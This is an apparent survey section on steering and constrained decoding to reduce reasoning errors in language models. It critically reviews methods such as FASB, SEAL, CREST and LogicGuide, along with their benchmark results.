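FASB first trains a probe on the output of every attention head at the last token of each labelled answer. It keeps the 24 heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out data, and each probe's weights θ also serve as that head's steering vector. As the model writes, FASB averages the probes' estimates after every token to get the probability that the answer is going wrong:

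p = average over the chosen heads of (1 − probability that the answer is truthful)

If p is above a threshold β, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and generates the rest of the answer with steering. It adds rθ to the output of each chosen head, where

r = αp

A higher estimate therefore leads to stronger steering. In the main results, β was 0.4 and α was 60. FASB checks from the tenth token until the trigger fires, so it rewinds at most once per answer.

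The score for open-ended answers multiplies the share that are truthful by the share that are informative, as judged by two fine-tuned language models. Llama-2-7B-chat gave these results:

| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Constant steering of every answer | 76.1 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 |
| FASB without rewinding | 62.1 |
| FASB | 80.6 |
| FASB with constant strength after the trigger | 82.1 |
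| FASB, rewinding to the start of the answer | 81.6 |
| Detection after the full answer, then rewinding to the start | 82.0 |

Steering without rewinding scored 18 points lower than steering with rewinding, and lower even than no steering. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after an error is detected comes too late. The results fit that explanation, but abrupt steering in the middle of a sentence could itself have lowered the score.

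On this score, a constant strength after the trigger did slightly better than a strength proportional to p. But proportional strength did better when the model had to choose the one correct answer from a list, with an accuracy of 48.7% compared with 43.0% for constant strength.

### How much does FASB depend on its trigger?

The trigger seems to matter less than starting early. At the main threshold, 304 of the 407 recorded detections came within the first ten tokens, and because FASB deletes ten tokens, it restarted those answers from the beginning. With a threshold of 0, which makes the trigger fire at the first check on every answer, the score was still 78.2. Choosing which answers to steer therefore added only about 2 points, and that gain is uncertain because the score varied by more than that between nearby thresholds, from 74.0 at 0.2 to 78.2 at 0.3.

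The threshold results also cast doubt on the unsteered baseline. FASB had the same score, 54.9, and the same shares of truthful and informative answers at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. The trigger presumably never fired at either threshold, so 54.9 should be the score without steering. The main comparison gives 66.5 instead, mainly because 99.5% of the unsteered answers there were rated informative, compared with about 84% at the high thresholds. If 54.9 is the right baseline, steering without rewinding raised the score by 7 points. The choice of baseline doesn't change the advantage of rewinding over not rewinding.

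None of this tests multi-step reasoning. A TruthfulQA answer is usually a sentence or two, and the desired change is similar for every question, namely avoiding a popular false belief. FASB also raised accuracy from 45.2% to 50.2% on WikiHop, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but the model chose its answer from a list and wrote no reasoning trace. In a long solution, an error could easily lie more than ten tokens before the point where a probe detects it. FASB would then keep the error and delete only some of its consequences.

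### Steering as a bad step begins

Steering at the start of a bad step could make rewinding unnecessary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try this in *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, using a method called Reasoning-Aware Activation Steering. They analysed thousands of reasoning traces and argue that models get locked into flawed patterns, a problem they call reasoning drift. The details and figures below come from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes.

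A small classifier assigns each step to one of eight kinds: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, consolidating results, managing uncertainty, checking, and giving the final answer. The data contain 100 resampled continuations for each step, which show how often a change at that step turns a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. This happened more than 47% of the time early in the trace and much less often later.

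The researchers take this as evidence that the first steps are decisive. But if half the original traces are right and half are wrong, a fresh attempt would reverse the outcome 50% of the time. A rate of 47% therefore suggests that the outcome was still almost entirely undecided early in the trace. The later fall shows that it became fixed after that, but the early figure can't show where.

Some transitions between steps were more common in failed traces. Both models tended to fail when they started planning before setting up the problem, or when they avoided dealing with uncertainty. The Llama model also tended to get stuck in one kind of step, while the Qwen model jumped between kinds.

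The method has a separate steering vector for each transition, up to 72 in total. For a transition from kind i to kind j, the vector is

v(i→j) = average of (activations on the better step − activations on the worse step)

Each pair contains two possible next steps after the same text, so the problem's content cancels out. During generation, the method compares the current activation with the average activations for good and bad versions of each transition. If the activation is closer to the bad average, the method adds the corresponding vector, weighted by the activation's similarity to that average. It can do this at any token, including the first tokens of a step.

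The table shows the percentage accuracy of two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | Llama-8B, no steering | Llama-8B, steered | Qwen-14B, no steering | Qwen-14B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 87.6 | 93.7 | 95.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 31.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
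| GPQA-Diamond | 50.5 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 57.6 |

These are large gains for steering. The 20.6-point rise on AIME 2024 amounts to about six of the 30 problems. The 5-point rise on GSM8K is better evidence because it amounts to about 67 of 1,319 problems, well beyond what chance would produce.

It is less clear that the gains come from correcting drift at the right moment. A version of contrastive activation addition raised the Llama model's score on AIME 2024 to 45.0%, about half of the full gain. Vectors with either the starting or the target kind chosen at random also did slightly better than no steering, but choosing both at random made results much worse. Matching the vector to the transition therefore seems to matter, but none of these comparisons varies only the timing.

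### Single tokens that decide the outcome

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the exact token at which a trace goes wrong. They gave seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters 230 mathematics problems each and had them write one solution per problem. They then sampled 64 continuations from every token position to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from there. A cliff token is one at which the estimated chance falls by more than

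0.1 + 1.645 × standard error of the difference

In practice, the fall has to be at least 18 percentage points. In one trace, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a second 7 instead of the 3, and from then on most continuations failed.

For each wrong trace with a cliff token, Ko and colleagues sampled 64 new continuations from just before the first cliff token and 64 from just after it. On GSM1K, a set of school problems similar to GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time when continuing from just before the cliff token and 23% of the time from just after it. The table gives the results for problems from MATH. Its last column shows the share of each model's cliff tokens, across all the tests, to which the model had assigned at least 99% probability.

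| Model | Wrong traces | Success from just before | Success from just after | Near-certain cliff tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 45% | 34% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9 | 58% | 43% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 48% | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21 | 44% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 54% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21 | 47% | 15% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22 | 43% | 23% | 9% |

Ko and colleagues chose these tokens because the success rate fell there, so a gap is expected. The new samples show that much of the fall was real, and that one token can make a large difference without any steering.

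The near-certain cliff tokens, however, are probably false alarms. The chance of success before a token is an average over all the tokens that could come next:

success before = Σ P(v) × success after v

Suppose the model writes a token with probability 0.99. Even if every alternative led to certain success, the alternatives would contribute only 0.01 to the average, so writing this token can lower the chance of success by at most 1 point. An apparent fall of 18 points must come almost entirely from sampling error or some other flaw in the measurement. With 64 samples and a true success rate of 50%, sampling error would produce a false cliff about once every 360 tokens. False cliffs would also explain why the gap between "before" and "after" is generally smaller in the models with more near-certain cliff tokens.

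### Where this suggests intervening

The same formula shows that a single token can be decisive only if the model had a realistic alternative. At such a token, going back one position and sampling again gives the model a fair chance of taking the other path. If the model had a 99% probability of writing a wrong number, its chance of success was already low before that token, and the decoder has to go back further or change the probabilities through steering or a constraint.

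Backtracking does not have to return to the visible mistake. In one AIME trace, the estimated chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. Neither token was the miscalculated number. The model later wrote "But wait", its estimated chance of success rose to 80%, and it solved the problem. Across all traces with a cliff token, where the chance of success drops sharply, 32% still ended in the right answer.

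Resampling before the chance of success has fallen to zero usually recovers more wrong traces than waiting until it has. *Critical Tokens Matter*, by Lin, Liang and colleagues, had earlier studied critical tokens. For their comparison, Ko and colleagues define these as tokens where the estimated chance of success reaches zero and then stays below 5%. Resampling from just before the first cliff token recovered more wrong traces than resampling from just before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the average success rate over all wrong traces was 43% from before the cliff token and 12% from before the critical token.

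A decisive token can also make a correct answer more likely. In one hand-picked example from *Token Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model's chance of answering an anatomy question correctly rose from about 30% to 80% when it stated the correct fact. The first word of that statement had only a 14% chance of appearing. A detector that looks only for errors would not flag a trace that left the fact out.

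Finding these tokens by brute force takes far too much compute for ordinary use. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 traces, or about 2.5 hours per trace, as well as the correct answers. A clue that takes less compute to obtain is whether the sampler picked a token other than the model's most likely one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at about 5% of all tokens but at 53% of the cliff tokens. A decoder could record those positions and, when a probe later detects an error, rewind to the most recent one instead of deleting a fixed number of tokens. None of these experiments tested that combination.

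## Does steering habits such as backtracking work better than steering towards correctness?

Steering a habit changes a model's behaviour more reliably than steering towards correctness does. Researchers can make a reasoning model backtrack, express doubt or test examples more or less often, but this does not necessarily reduce its mistakes. The most dependable benefit is a shorter reasoning trace at about the same accuracy. The largest accuracy gains seem to come from tests in which the unsteered model often ran out of tokens or got stuck in a loop.

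Habits are probably easier to steer than correctness, for the same reason that refusal is. A model that checks its work too often needs roughly the same change to its activations in every problem.

### Building a vector for a habit

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built vectors for four habits: backtracking, voicing uncertainty, testing an example and bringing in outside knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, including spatial puzzles and probability questions. Three distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, attempted the tasks, and GPT-4o labelled each passage of their reasoning traces by habit.

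For each habit c, the vector is a difference of means:

v(c) = average activation in passages showing c − average activation over all traces

The first average includes the token just before each passage, where the model is about to change course. To choose a layer, the researchers estimated how much adding the vector at that token would change the next-token prediction. They used attribution patching, which multiplies the vector by a gradient instead of rerunning the model for each layer. They chose the layer with the largest estimated effect, excluding early layers where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the 8B Llama model, layer 17 in the 1.5B Qwen model and layer 29 in the 14B Qwen model.

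On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally raised the share of tokens showing the target habit, and subtracting it lowered that share. Venhoff and colleagues chart the sizes of these changes, which measure behaviour, not whether the answers were right. They capped responses at 1,000 tokens, but distilled models often write several thousand on competition problems, so on hard tasks the test would cover only the start of a trace.

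A vector that triggers a habit may not be how the model normally starts it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* describes a backtracking vector for the distilled 8B Llama model that worked best when derived from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. This vector could trigger backtracking but predicted it poorly, unlike error probes, which could predict failures but not prevent them. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though the vector had a larger effect.

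The researchers also computed the vector from the activations of the original Llama model, which DeepSeek had not trained to reason. This vector still made the distilled model backtrack, but it didn't make the original model do so.

### Steering a base model to reason like a thinking model

In a follow-up, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), base models imitate whole reasoning traces. A thinking model, meaning one trained to reason at length, selects which habit should come next, and a base model writes the text.

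The researchers sorted 430,122 sentences from thinking models' traces into roughly 10 to 20 categories, using a small neural network instead of human-chosen labels. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to write the thinking model's sentences. They also trained one general vector, the bias vector, on randomly chosen stretches of the traces.

During generation, the thinking model processes the text so far, and a classifier on its activations picks a category. The base model then produces candidate next tokens with that category's steering vector applied at several strengths and over several spans of earlier tokens. The system keeps the candidate to which the thinking model assigns the highest probability.

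The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500. The gap is the difference between the base model and the thinking model.

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% | 15.8% |
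| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% | 12.0% |

The last row is the paper's headline result, but results for the two smallest models were far weaker. On the easier GSM8K, Llama recovered 56% of its gap. The larger Qwen models recovered 58–82% of theirs, but those gaps were less than 4 points.

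Much of the improvement in the best result does not depend on choosing the right habit. With the bias vector alone, Qwen2.5-32B scored 76.8%, a gain of 13.4 points out of the 21 in the best result. Venhoff and colleagues found that this vector captures general features of style, such as fuller explanations. The model scored 77.8% when categories were chosen at random and 77.2% when random vectors replaced the category vectors. Using the right vectors at the right moments therefore added about 7 points, or at least 33 of the 500 problems. That difference would be significant in a paired test unless the two runs being compared differed on more than about 280 problems.

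Venhoff and colleagues conclude that thinking models mainly learn when to use skills that base models already have. They argue that about 15 vectors hold too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of problems. But the thinking model also chooses among candidate tokens. If it chose among four candidates at 50 positions, its choices could carry up to 100 bits, more than enough to specify a numerical answer. The versions with random categories or vectors may have included the same selection step, but selection could help more when the vectors produce better candidates.

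Text can also bring out some of this ability. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting the response of the base model Olmo-3-7B with a short cue containing "okay" raised its accuracy. The average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but the extra length does not fully explain the gain, because other openings led to responses about twice as long as those with the cue and scored lower than using no cue.

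### Three ways to curb overthinking

Most methods that steer habits to raise accuracy try to reduce needless checking and switching between approaches. One is SEAL, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that wrong traces contained many more reflections and changes of approach than right ones on problems of similar difficulty. This doesn't show that the extra checking and switching caused the failures, because a model may also do more of both when it hasn't found the answer.

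SEAL splits the traces for 1,000 training problems at paragraph breaks and sorts the steps by keyword. A step that starts with "Wait" counts as reflection, one that starts with "Alternatively" counts as a transition, and a step with none of the listed words or phrases counts as execution. The vector is

v = average over execution steps − average over reflection and transition steps

where each activation comes from the step's paragraph break. SEAL adds v at every paragraph break during generation. With greedy decoding on MATH-500, the 1.5B distilled Qwen model rose from 67.0% to 78.0% and used 30% fewer tokens. The 7B version rose from 85.8% to 89.4% with 21% fewer tokens. Weakening execution instead lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 65.0%.

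CREST, from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, uses similar keywords but works on individual attention heads. It trains a probe on each head to distinguish reflective steps from straightforward ones and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. Each head's vector v is its average output on reflective steps, with some noise removed. After every step, CREST removes the component of the head's output x along v and restores the original length:

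x′ = ‖x‖ · (x − (x · v)v) / ‖x − (x · v)v‖

Here v has length 1, which avoids having to choose a steering strength. But because v is an average rather than a difference, it may also contain features that reflective steps share with all other steps.

Too little checking can also cause errors, and ReBalance, from Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, steers in both directions. It measures the model's confidence in a step as the geometric mean of the highest next-token probability at each of the step's n tokens:

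c = exp((1/n) Σ ln p_max(t))

Low confidence that varies a lot between recent steps counts as overthinking. High, steady confidence counts as underthinking, or settling on an answer too soon. The vector v points from the average underthinking state to the average overthinking state. At the first token of each step, ReBalance adds αv, with

α = sign(c − τ) · B · tanh(|c − τ|)

The threshold τ is a high quantile of confidence on training data, and the factor B depends on confidence and its recent variation. The method pushes the model towards exploring at steps where its confidence is above τ, and towards finishing at all other steps. Because τ is high, most steps get a push towards finishing.

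In the reported tests, ReBalance shortened traces and raised accuracy across four models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, the model had to solve −4 < x⁴ + 4x² < 21, and its first answer wrongly left out x = 0. Without steering, it corrected the mistake but went on checking other values, using 1,659 tokens. With an earlier method of reducing overthinking, it kept the wrong answer and stopped after 534 tokens. With ReBalance, it made the one useful check and finished in 875 tokens.

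A later method from *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) moves activations back into the region where efficient reasoning steps cluster. It also improved performance while using fewer tokens.

### Does the word "wait" identify the habit?

SEAL and CREST both use keywords to find the steps from which they build their vectors. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests how repeatable those steps are. The researchers cut the 1.5B model's traces at 541 points where keywords marked the start of a reflection or transition, then sampled ten new continuations from each point.

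At 54% of the points, the habit never reappeared. On average it reappeared 16.7% of the time, and only 36 points (6.7%) reached the researchers' threshold of 80%. They conclude that most keyword matches are coincidences, and that including them dilutes the vector. If a share p of the points contains the habit's signal δ and the rest contain none, the average difference is only pδ, while the noise stays about the same.

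However, a low repeat rate does not prove that the original step was a false detection. A model that backtracks at a given point only 30% of the time is still backtracking in those cases. The filter selects places where the model is already strongly inclined to reflect, and the vector may be cleaner for that reason.

The filtered vector worked better. The researchers built it from the 36 repeatable points, removed directions related to problem content, and applied it at paragraph breaks, as SEAL does. On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token limit, accuracy was 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with SEAL and 78.4% with the new vector, while average length fell from 1,547 words to 1,008. Just adding "use less reflection" to the prompt gave 67.2% accuracy.

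In tests with a limit of 1,024 tokens, vectors from the filtered points averaged 49.6%, compared with 42.5% for vectors from equally many randomly chosen points and 42.6% for SEAL. Using fewer points therefore does not by itself explain the improvement. However, the researchers chose the 80% threshold on the same 500 problems, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

### Better reasoning or just finishing in time?

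A model that hits its token limit before giving an answer usually scores zero, even if its reasoning was sound. Steering that shortens traces can therefore raise accuracy without preventing any reasoning errors. In one setting, the 1.5B distilled Qwen model on MATH-500, SEAL's results suggest that this happens often.

| Source of the scores | Decoding | Token limit | No steering | SEAL | Change |
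|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliable Control-Point Selection* | Greedy | 1,024 | 18.2 | 42.6 | +24.4 |
| *Reliable Control-Point Selection* | Greedy | 4,096 | 60.8 | 73.4 | +12.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Greedy | As in their tests | 67.0 | 78.0 | +11.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Sampling | As in their tests | 79.9 | 81.6 | +1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sampling | 32,768 | 84.0 | 81.6 | −2.4 |

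SEAL helps less as the unsteered model does better, and stops helping when the model has plenty of tokens to finish. The steered score is 81.6% in both of the last two rows, so only the baseline determines whether the result is a gain or a loss. The vectors and settings varied somewhat between teams, but the CREST and SEAL teams share an author, so unfamiliarity with the implementation is unlikely to explain the loss.

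The decoding method also affects accuracy. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 12.9 points, more than SEAL did. Greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop because it always makes the same choice in the same state, and either steering or sampling can break the loop. In one of their examples, the 7B model reached the correct answer of 12 several times, kept rechecking it, and finished with a wrong one.

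*The Coupling Tax* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how large the effect of a token limit can be. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy was 99.0% for traces that finished and 31.8% for those that did not. If F is the share that finish, then

accuracy = 0.990F + 0.318(1 − F)

Raising F from 60% to 80% would raise accuracy from 72% to 86% if both success rates stayed the same. The real gain would probably be smaller, because traces that finish without help tend to be on easier problems.

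Cutting reasoning short can improve accuracy without steering, even when the token limit is generous. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested this on programming tasks by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning after a set number of tokens, then letting the model answer within a total limit of 32,000 tokens. With a suitable cut-off, Qwen3-8B and two other models beat their usual accuracy. The best cut-off differed between models, and some models did better with more reasoning on harder tasks.

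Shorter wrong traces are not clear evidence of better reasoning either. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) describes steering Llama-3.1-8B on logic puzzles. Traces that had been wrong became 9.8 steps shorter on average, while those that had been right became 2.1 steps longer. The researchers suggest that steering removed unproductive loops. But if some wrong traces were unusually long, almost any disturbance would tend to shorten them.

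### What remains when there is room to finish

The CREST experiments are a better test of whether steering prevents errors because few traces reached the 32,768-token limit. The table shows selected results, with the distilled Qwen models listed as R1.

| Model | Test (problems) | Accuracy before | Accuracy with CREST | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | MATH-500 (500) | 84.0 | 84.8 | −25% |
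| R1-1.5B | AMC 2023 (40) | 72.5 | 90.0 | −38% |
| R1-7B | MATH-500 (500) | 91.6 | 92.4 | −34% |
| R1-7B | AIME 2025 (30) | 43.3 | 43.3 | −33% |
| R1-7B | AIME 2022–24 (90) | 44.4 | 44.4 | −31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 (30) | 50.0 | 56.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2022–24 (90) | 78.0 | 78.0 | −9% |
| Qwen3-30B | LiveCodeBench | 66.5 | 73.1 | 0% |

Most rows show fewer tokens at about equal accuracy, which saves computing time and indicates that much of the removed checking was unnecessary.

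The gains in accuracy are harder to trust. The 17.5-point rise on AMC 2023 amounts to seven problems. If CREST fixed eight and broke one, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, and this was the best of many comparisons. The paper also gives two results for the 1.5B model on AIME 2025, a rise from 20.0% to 30.0% in one table and from 17.0% to 20.3% in another. Zhang and colleagues used AIME 2022–24 both to choose what share of heads to steer and to test the method.

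CREST also produced a large gain on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, raising the 32B distilled model's score from 32.3% to 40.9%, but the baseline is suspiciously low. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 60.5% for the same model without steering, under the same sampling settings and token limit. Part of CREST's gain may come from fixing a problem with how the model gave its answers.

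Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose by 6.6 points with no change in length, which is the best sign of an improvement beyond shortening. SEAL also raised QwQ-32B's LiveCodeBench score from 76.2% to 82.8%, averaged over three sampled runs, although it shortened the traces by 12%.

Longer reasoning sometimes helps too. In *ThinkEdit* (2025), steering distilled models towards longer reasoning on GSM8K raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10% and also improved the 14B model's. Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in every model tested. SEAL, however, shortened traces on the same dataset and raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 74.1% to 82.0%, again with greedy decoding. Evidently, whether a model should check more or less depends on whether it tends to loop or to stop too soon.

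Two papers also report gains from more flexible methods. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that splits activations into many separate features, and steers with those tied to particular strategies. Redirecting models from wrong paths this way raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. *RISER* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small router to combine reasoning vectors for each problem, which improved average accuracy by 3.4–6.5%. The router learns from rewards for solving tasks, so, like the trained vectors discussed earlier, it can improve scores through anything that earns a reward.

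To separate the two explanations, one could compare accuracy only on problems where the model finished its trace both with and without steering. Any gain on those problems could not come from avoiding the token limit.

### Two unrelated directions that both change backtracking

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they never change. Cheng and colleagues sampled traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five tests and marked every sentence that proposed an answer. In 84–89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it did so five to nine times on average.

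To look for a cause, they paused the model at each proposal and added a prompt asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference between average activations at high and low ratings as a confidence direction. For a commitment direction, they subtracted the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final proposals, the ones after which the model stopped reasoning.

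The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers where confidence steering worked best. A step along one therefore moves the activation less than 3% as far along the other. Yet steering along either one changed the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". The table gives the change in percentage points.

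| Model | Direction | Steering towards confidence or commitment | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | −22 | +36 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | −30 | +26 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | −22 | +42 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | −24 | +40 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | −34 | +40 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | −38 | +43 |

Two perpendicular directions can both affect backtracking. Suppose the tendency to backtrack falls as the sum of two numbers in the activation rises. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but equal steps along them raise the sum by the same amount. If the model's stated confidence depends only on the first number, steering along (1, 0) changes both stated confidence and backtracking, while steering along (0, 1) changes only backtracking. Cheng and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, since the commitment direction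 affected stated confidence much less than the confidence direction did. A vector that controls backtracking therefore may not be the only one that does, or the one the model normally uses.

Steering away from confidence mostly produced extra checking with no benefit. When Cheng and colleagues steered continuously from an earlier proposal onward, traces grew by about 2,500 tokens and 4.75 proposals on average, with little change in accuracy. They had chosen the steering strengths partly to keep accuracy steady, so other strengths might still help. However, extra proposals add little when the model keeps repeating the same answer. In the ChainSearch puzzles, Nwadike and colleagues likewise found that steering for correctness changed trace length and how often the model backtracked, but did not consistently improve its reasoning.

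Steering towards confidence from an earlier proposal onward shortened traces by about 1,300 tokens with little loss of accuracy. Steering from the start of a trace cut length by 8–20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and Olmo's score on the AIME 2026 competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began only after the model had written 5,000 tokens, Olmo scored 79.2%, but the average reduction in its trace length across the five tests fell from 15% to 7%.

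## How can a decoding constraint rule out a wrong reasoning step?

A decoding constraint can rule out a wrong reasoning step if a program can work out, at every token, which continuations are still allowed. This is possible in formal logic, board games and some puzzles, where a constraint makes invalid steps impossible instead of just less likely. But the model can still misstate the problem before the checking starts, or take valid steps that don't lead to a solution. Blocking tokens one at a time also distorts the model's choices, sometimes badly.

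### From a rule to a mask

Constrained decoding adds a second program to the generation loop, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls a completion engine. It can be a parser for a grammar or a checker that keeps track of a chessboard or a proof. Each token then takes four steps:

1. The checker updates its state from the text so far.
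2. It computes the set A of tokens that can still lead to an allowed output.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest.
4. It samples a token and adds it to the text.

For a token v in A, the new probability is

Q(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u)

where the sum runs over the tokens u in A.

*Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) gives a small example from propositional logic. Its proofs use resolution, a rule that combines a statement containing x with one containing "not x" and drops x and "not x" from the result. From the statements "1", "not 1 or 2" and "not 2", resolution can produce "2" or "not 1", which the model has to write as (2) or (−1). The checker therefore allows only an opening bracket at first, then either a 2 or a minus sign. If the model picks the 2, only a closing bracket may follow. The model chooses only between the two valid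 steps, because the mask leaves one option at every other point.

### Three kinds of constraint

Format constraints restrict the layout of the output, validity constraints restrict the possible answers, and reasoning constraints restrict the steps the model can take. Only reasoning constraints act on the content of intermediate steps. In the earlier problem about 52 cows, the model multiplied 260 litres a day by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. The table shows which rules would have prevented this error.

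| Kind | Rule | Blocks the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The last line must be "Answer:" and a number | No |
| Validity | The answer must be a positive number of litres | No |
| Reasoning | Every equation must be true | No, because 260 × 30 = 7,800 is true |
| Reasoning | The number of days in a week must be 7 | Yes |

Only the last rule works, and someone has to supply it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out the same gap in programming, where a database query can be grammatical and still retrieve the wrong data.

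According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), constraining the reasoning can improve it only under a condition on the traces that the constraint allows. A simple calculation shows why some such condition is necessary. Suppose a rule allows a share s of the traces the model would write, and that the model answers correctly in a share a of the allowed traces and a share f of the forbidden ones. Keeping only the allowed traces changes accuracy by

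a − [sa + (1 − s)f] = (1 − s)(a − f)

A decoding constraint helps only if the reasoning traces it forbids are worse than those it allows. There is little reason to expect this of a layout rule, and *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) warns that a format mask on the reasoning can discard logically valid traces over minor formatting violations.

Some reasoning constraints check facts instead of inferences. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) takes its facts from a knowledge graph, a network of links such as "Paris is the capital of France". It stores paths through the graph in a trie, a tree that lists the possible continuations of each prefix, so the model can write only paths that exist. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) constrains the model while it writes facts but not while it writes the text between them. Under either constraint, the model can still write a path of true facts that doesn't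 answer the question.

### LogicGuide: a theorem prover lists the next steps

The clearest example of a reasoning constraint is LogicGuide, from *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023). It uses a theorem prover called Peano. Most theorem provers check existing proofs, but Peano can also list every inference that follows in one step from the current assumptions and earlier conclusions. LogicGuide turns this list into a mask.

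The model first restates the problem in formal notation. It declares the objects, properties and relations, writes each premise as an axiom, and sets a goal to prove or disprove. LogicGuide forces these statements to be well formed but can't check whether they mean the same as the original sentences.

The model then reasons in ordinary language, but before each step it writes a marker that opens an inference block. Inside the block it can write only an inference from Peano's list, selected according to the model's own probabilities. After the block closes, the constraint no longer applies, and the model restates the inference as an ordinary sentence. The model learns this routine from two worked examples in the prompt.

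In the earlier puzzle about Fae the cat, the list would at first contain only "Fae is a carnivore". It would then contain "Fae is not herbivorous", which completes the proof, and "Fae is a mammal", which doesn't help.

Poesia and colleagues tested LogicGuide on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B, all far weaker than current models. It raised accuracy by up to 35 points. The two GPT models became nearly perfect on PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's set of puzzles, and went from chance to about 80% on ProofWriter, a similar set with randomly generated rules. LLaMA gained 10–20 points on the PrOntoQA puzzles with false or invented rules. Its accuracy fell on ProofWriter and on puzzles whose rules match common sense, which it could answer without reasoning.

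The benefit was larger for problems that needed more steps, as one would expect from a method that removes errors at each step. If a model gets each inference right 90% of the time, a five-step argument is sound only 59% of the time.

LogicGuide also reduced the belief bias that Valentino and colleagues tried to reduce by steering. When the conclusions of syllogisms agreed with common sense, the unguided models tended to label every argument valid and scored close to chance. With LogicGuide, the GPT models scored nearly perfectly whether or not the conclusions were believable. Some bias remained outside the inference blocks. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo validly derived that Sam is a sheep, but then rejected this because Sam is a snake and did not finish the puzzle.

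### Wrong premises and pointless steps

The models still failed in two main ways. The first was to formalise a premise wrongly, so that later inferences were valid but might not apply to the real problem. However, the models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because LLaMA had dropped a "not" from a premise.

More often, a bad premise left the model with no inferences to make. LLaMA might write "sees" in one axiom and "see" in another, and Peano would treat them as unrelated relations. In 78% of cases where no inferences were left, the model answered that the conclusion was unknown, although no example in the prompt showed that answer. Among the unguided models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained, in 9% of its answers.

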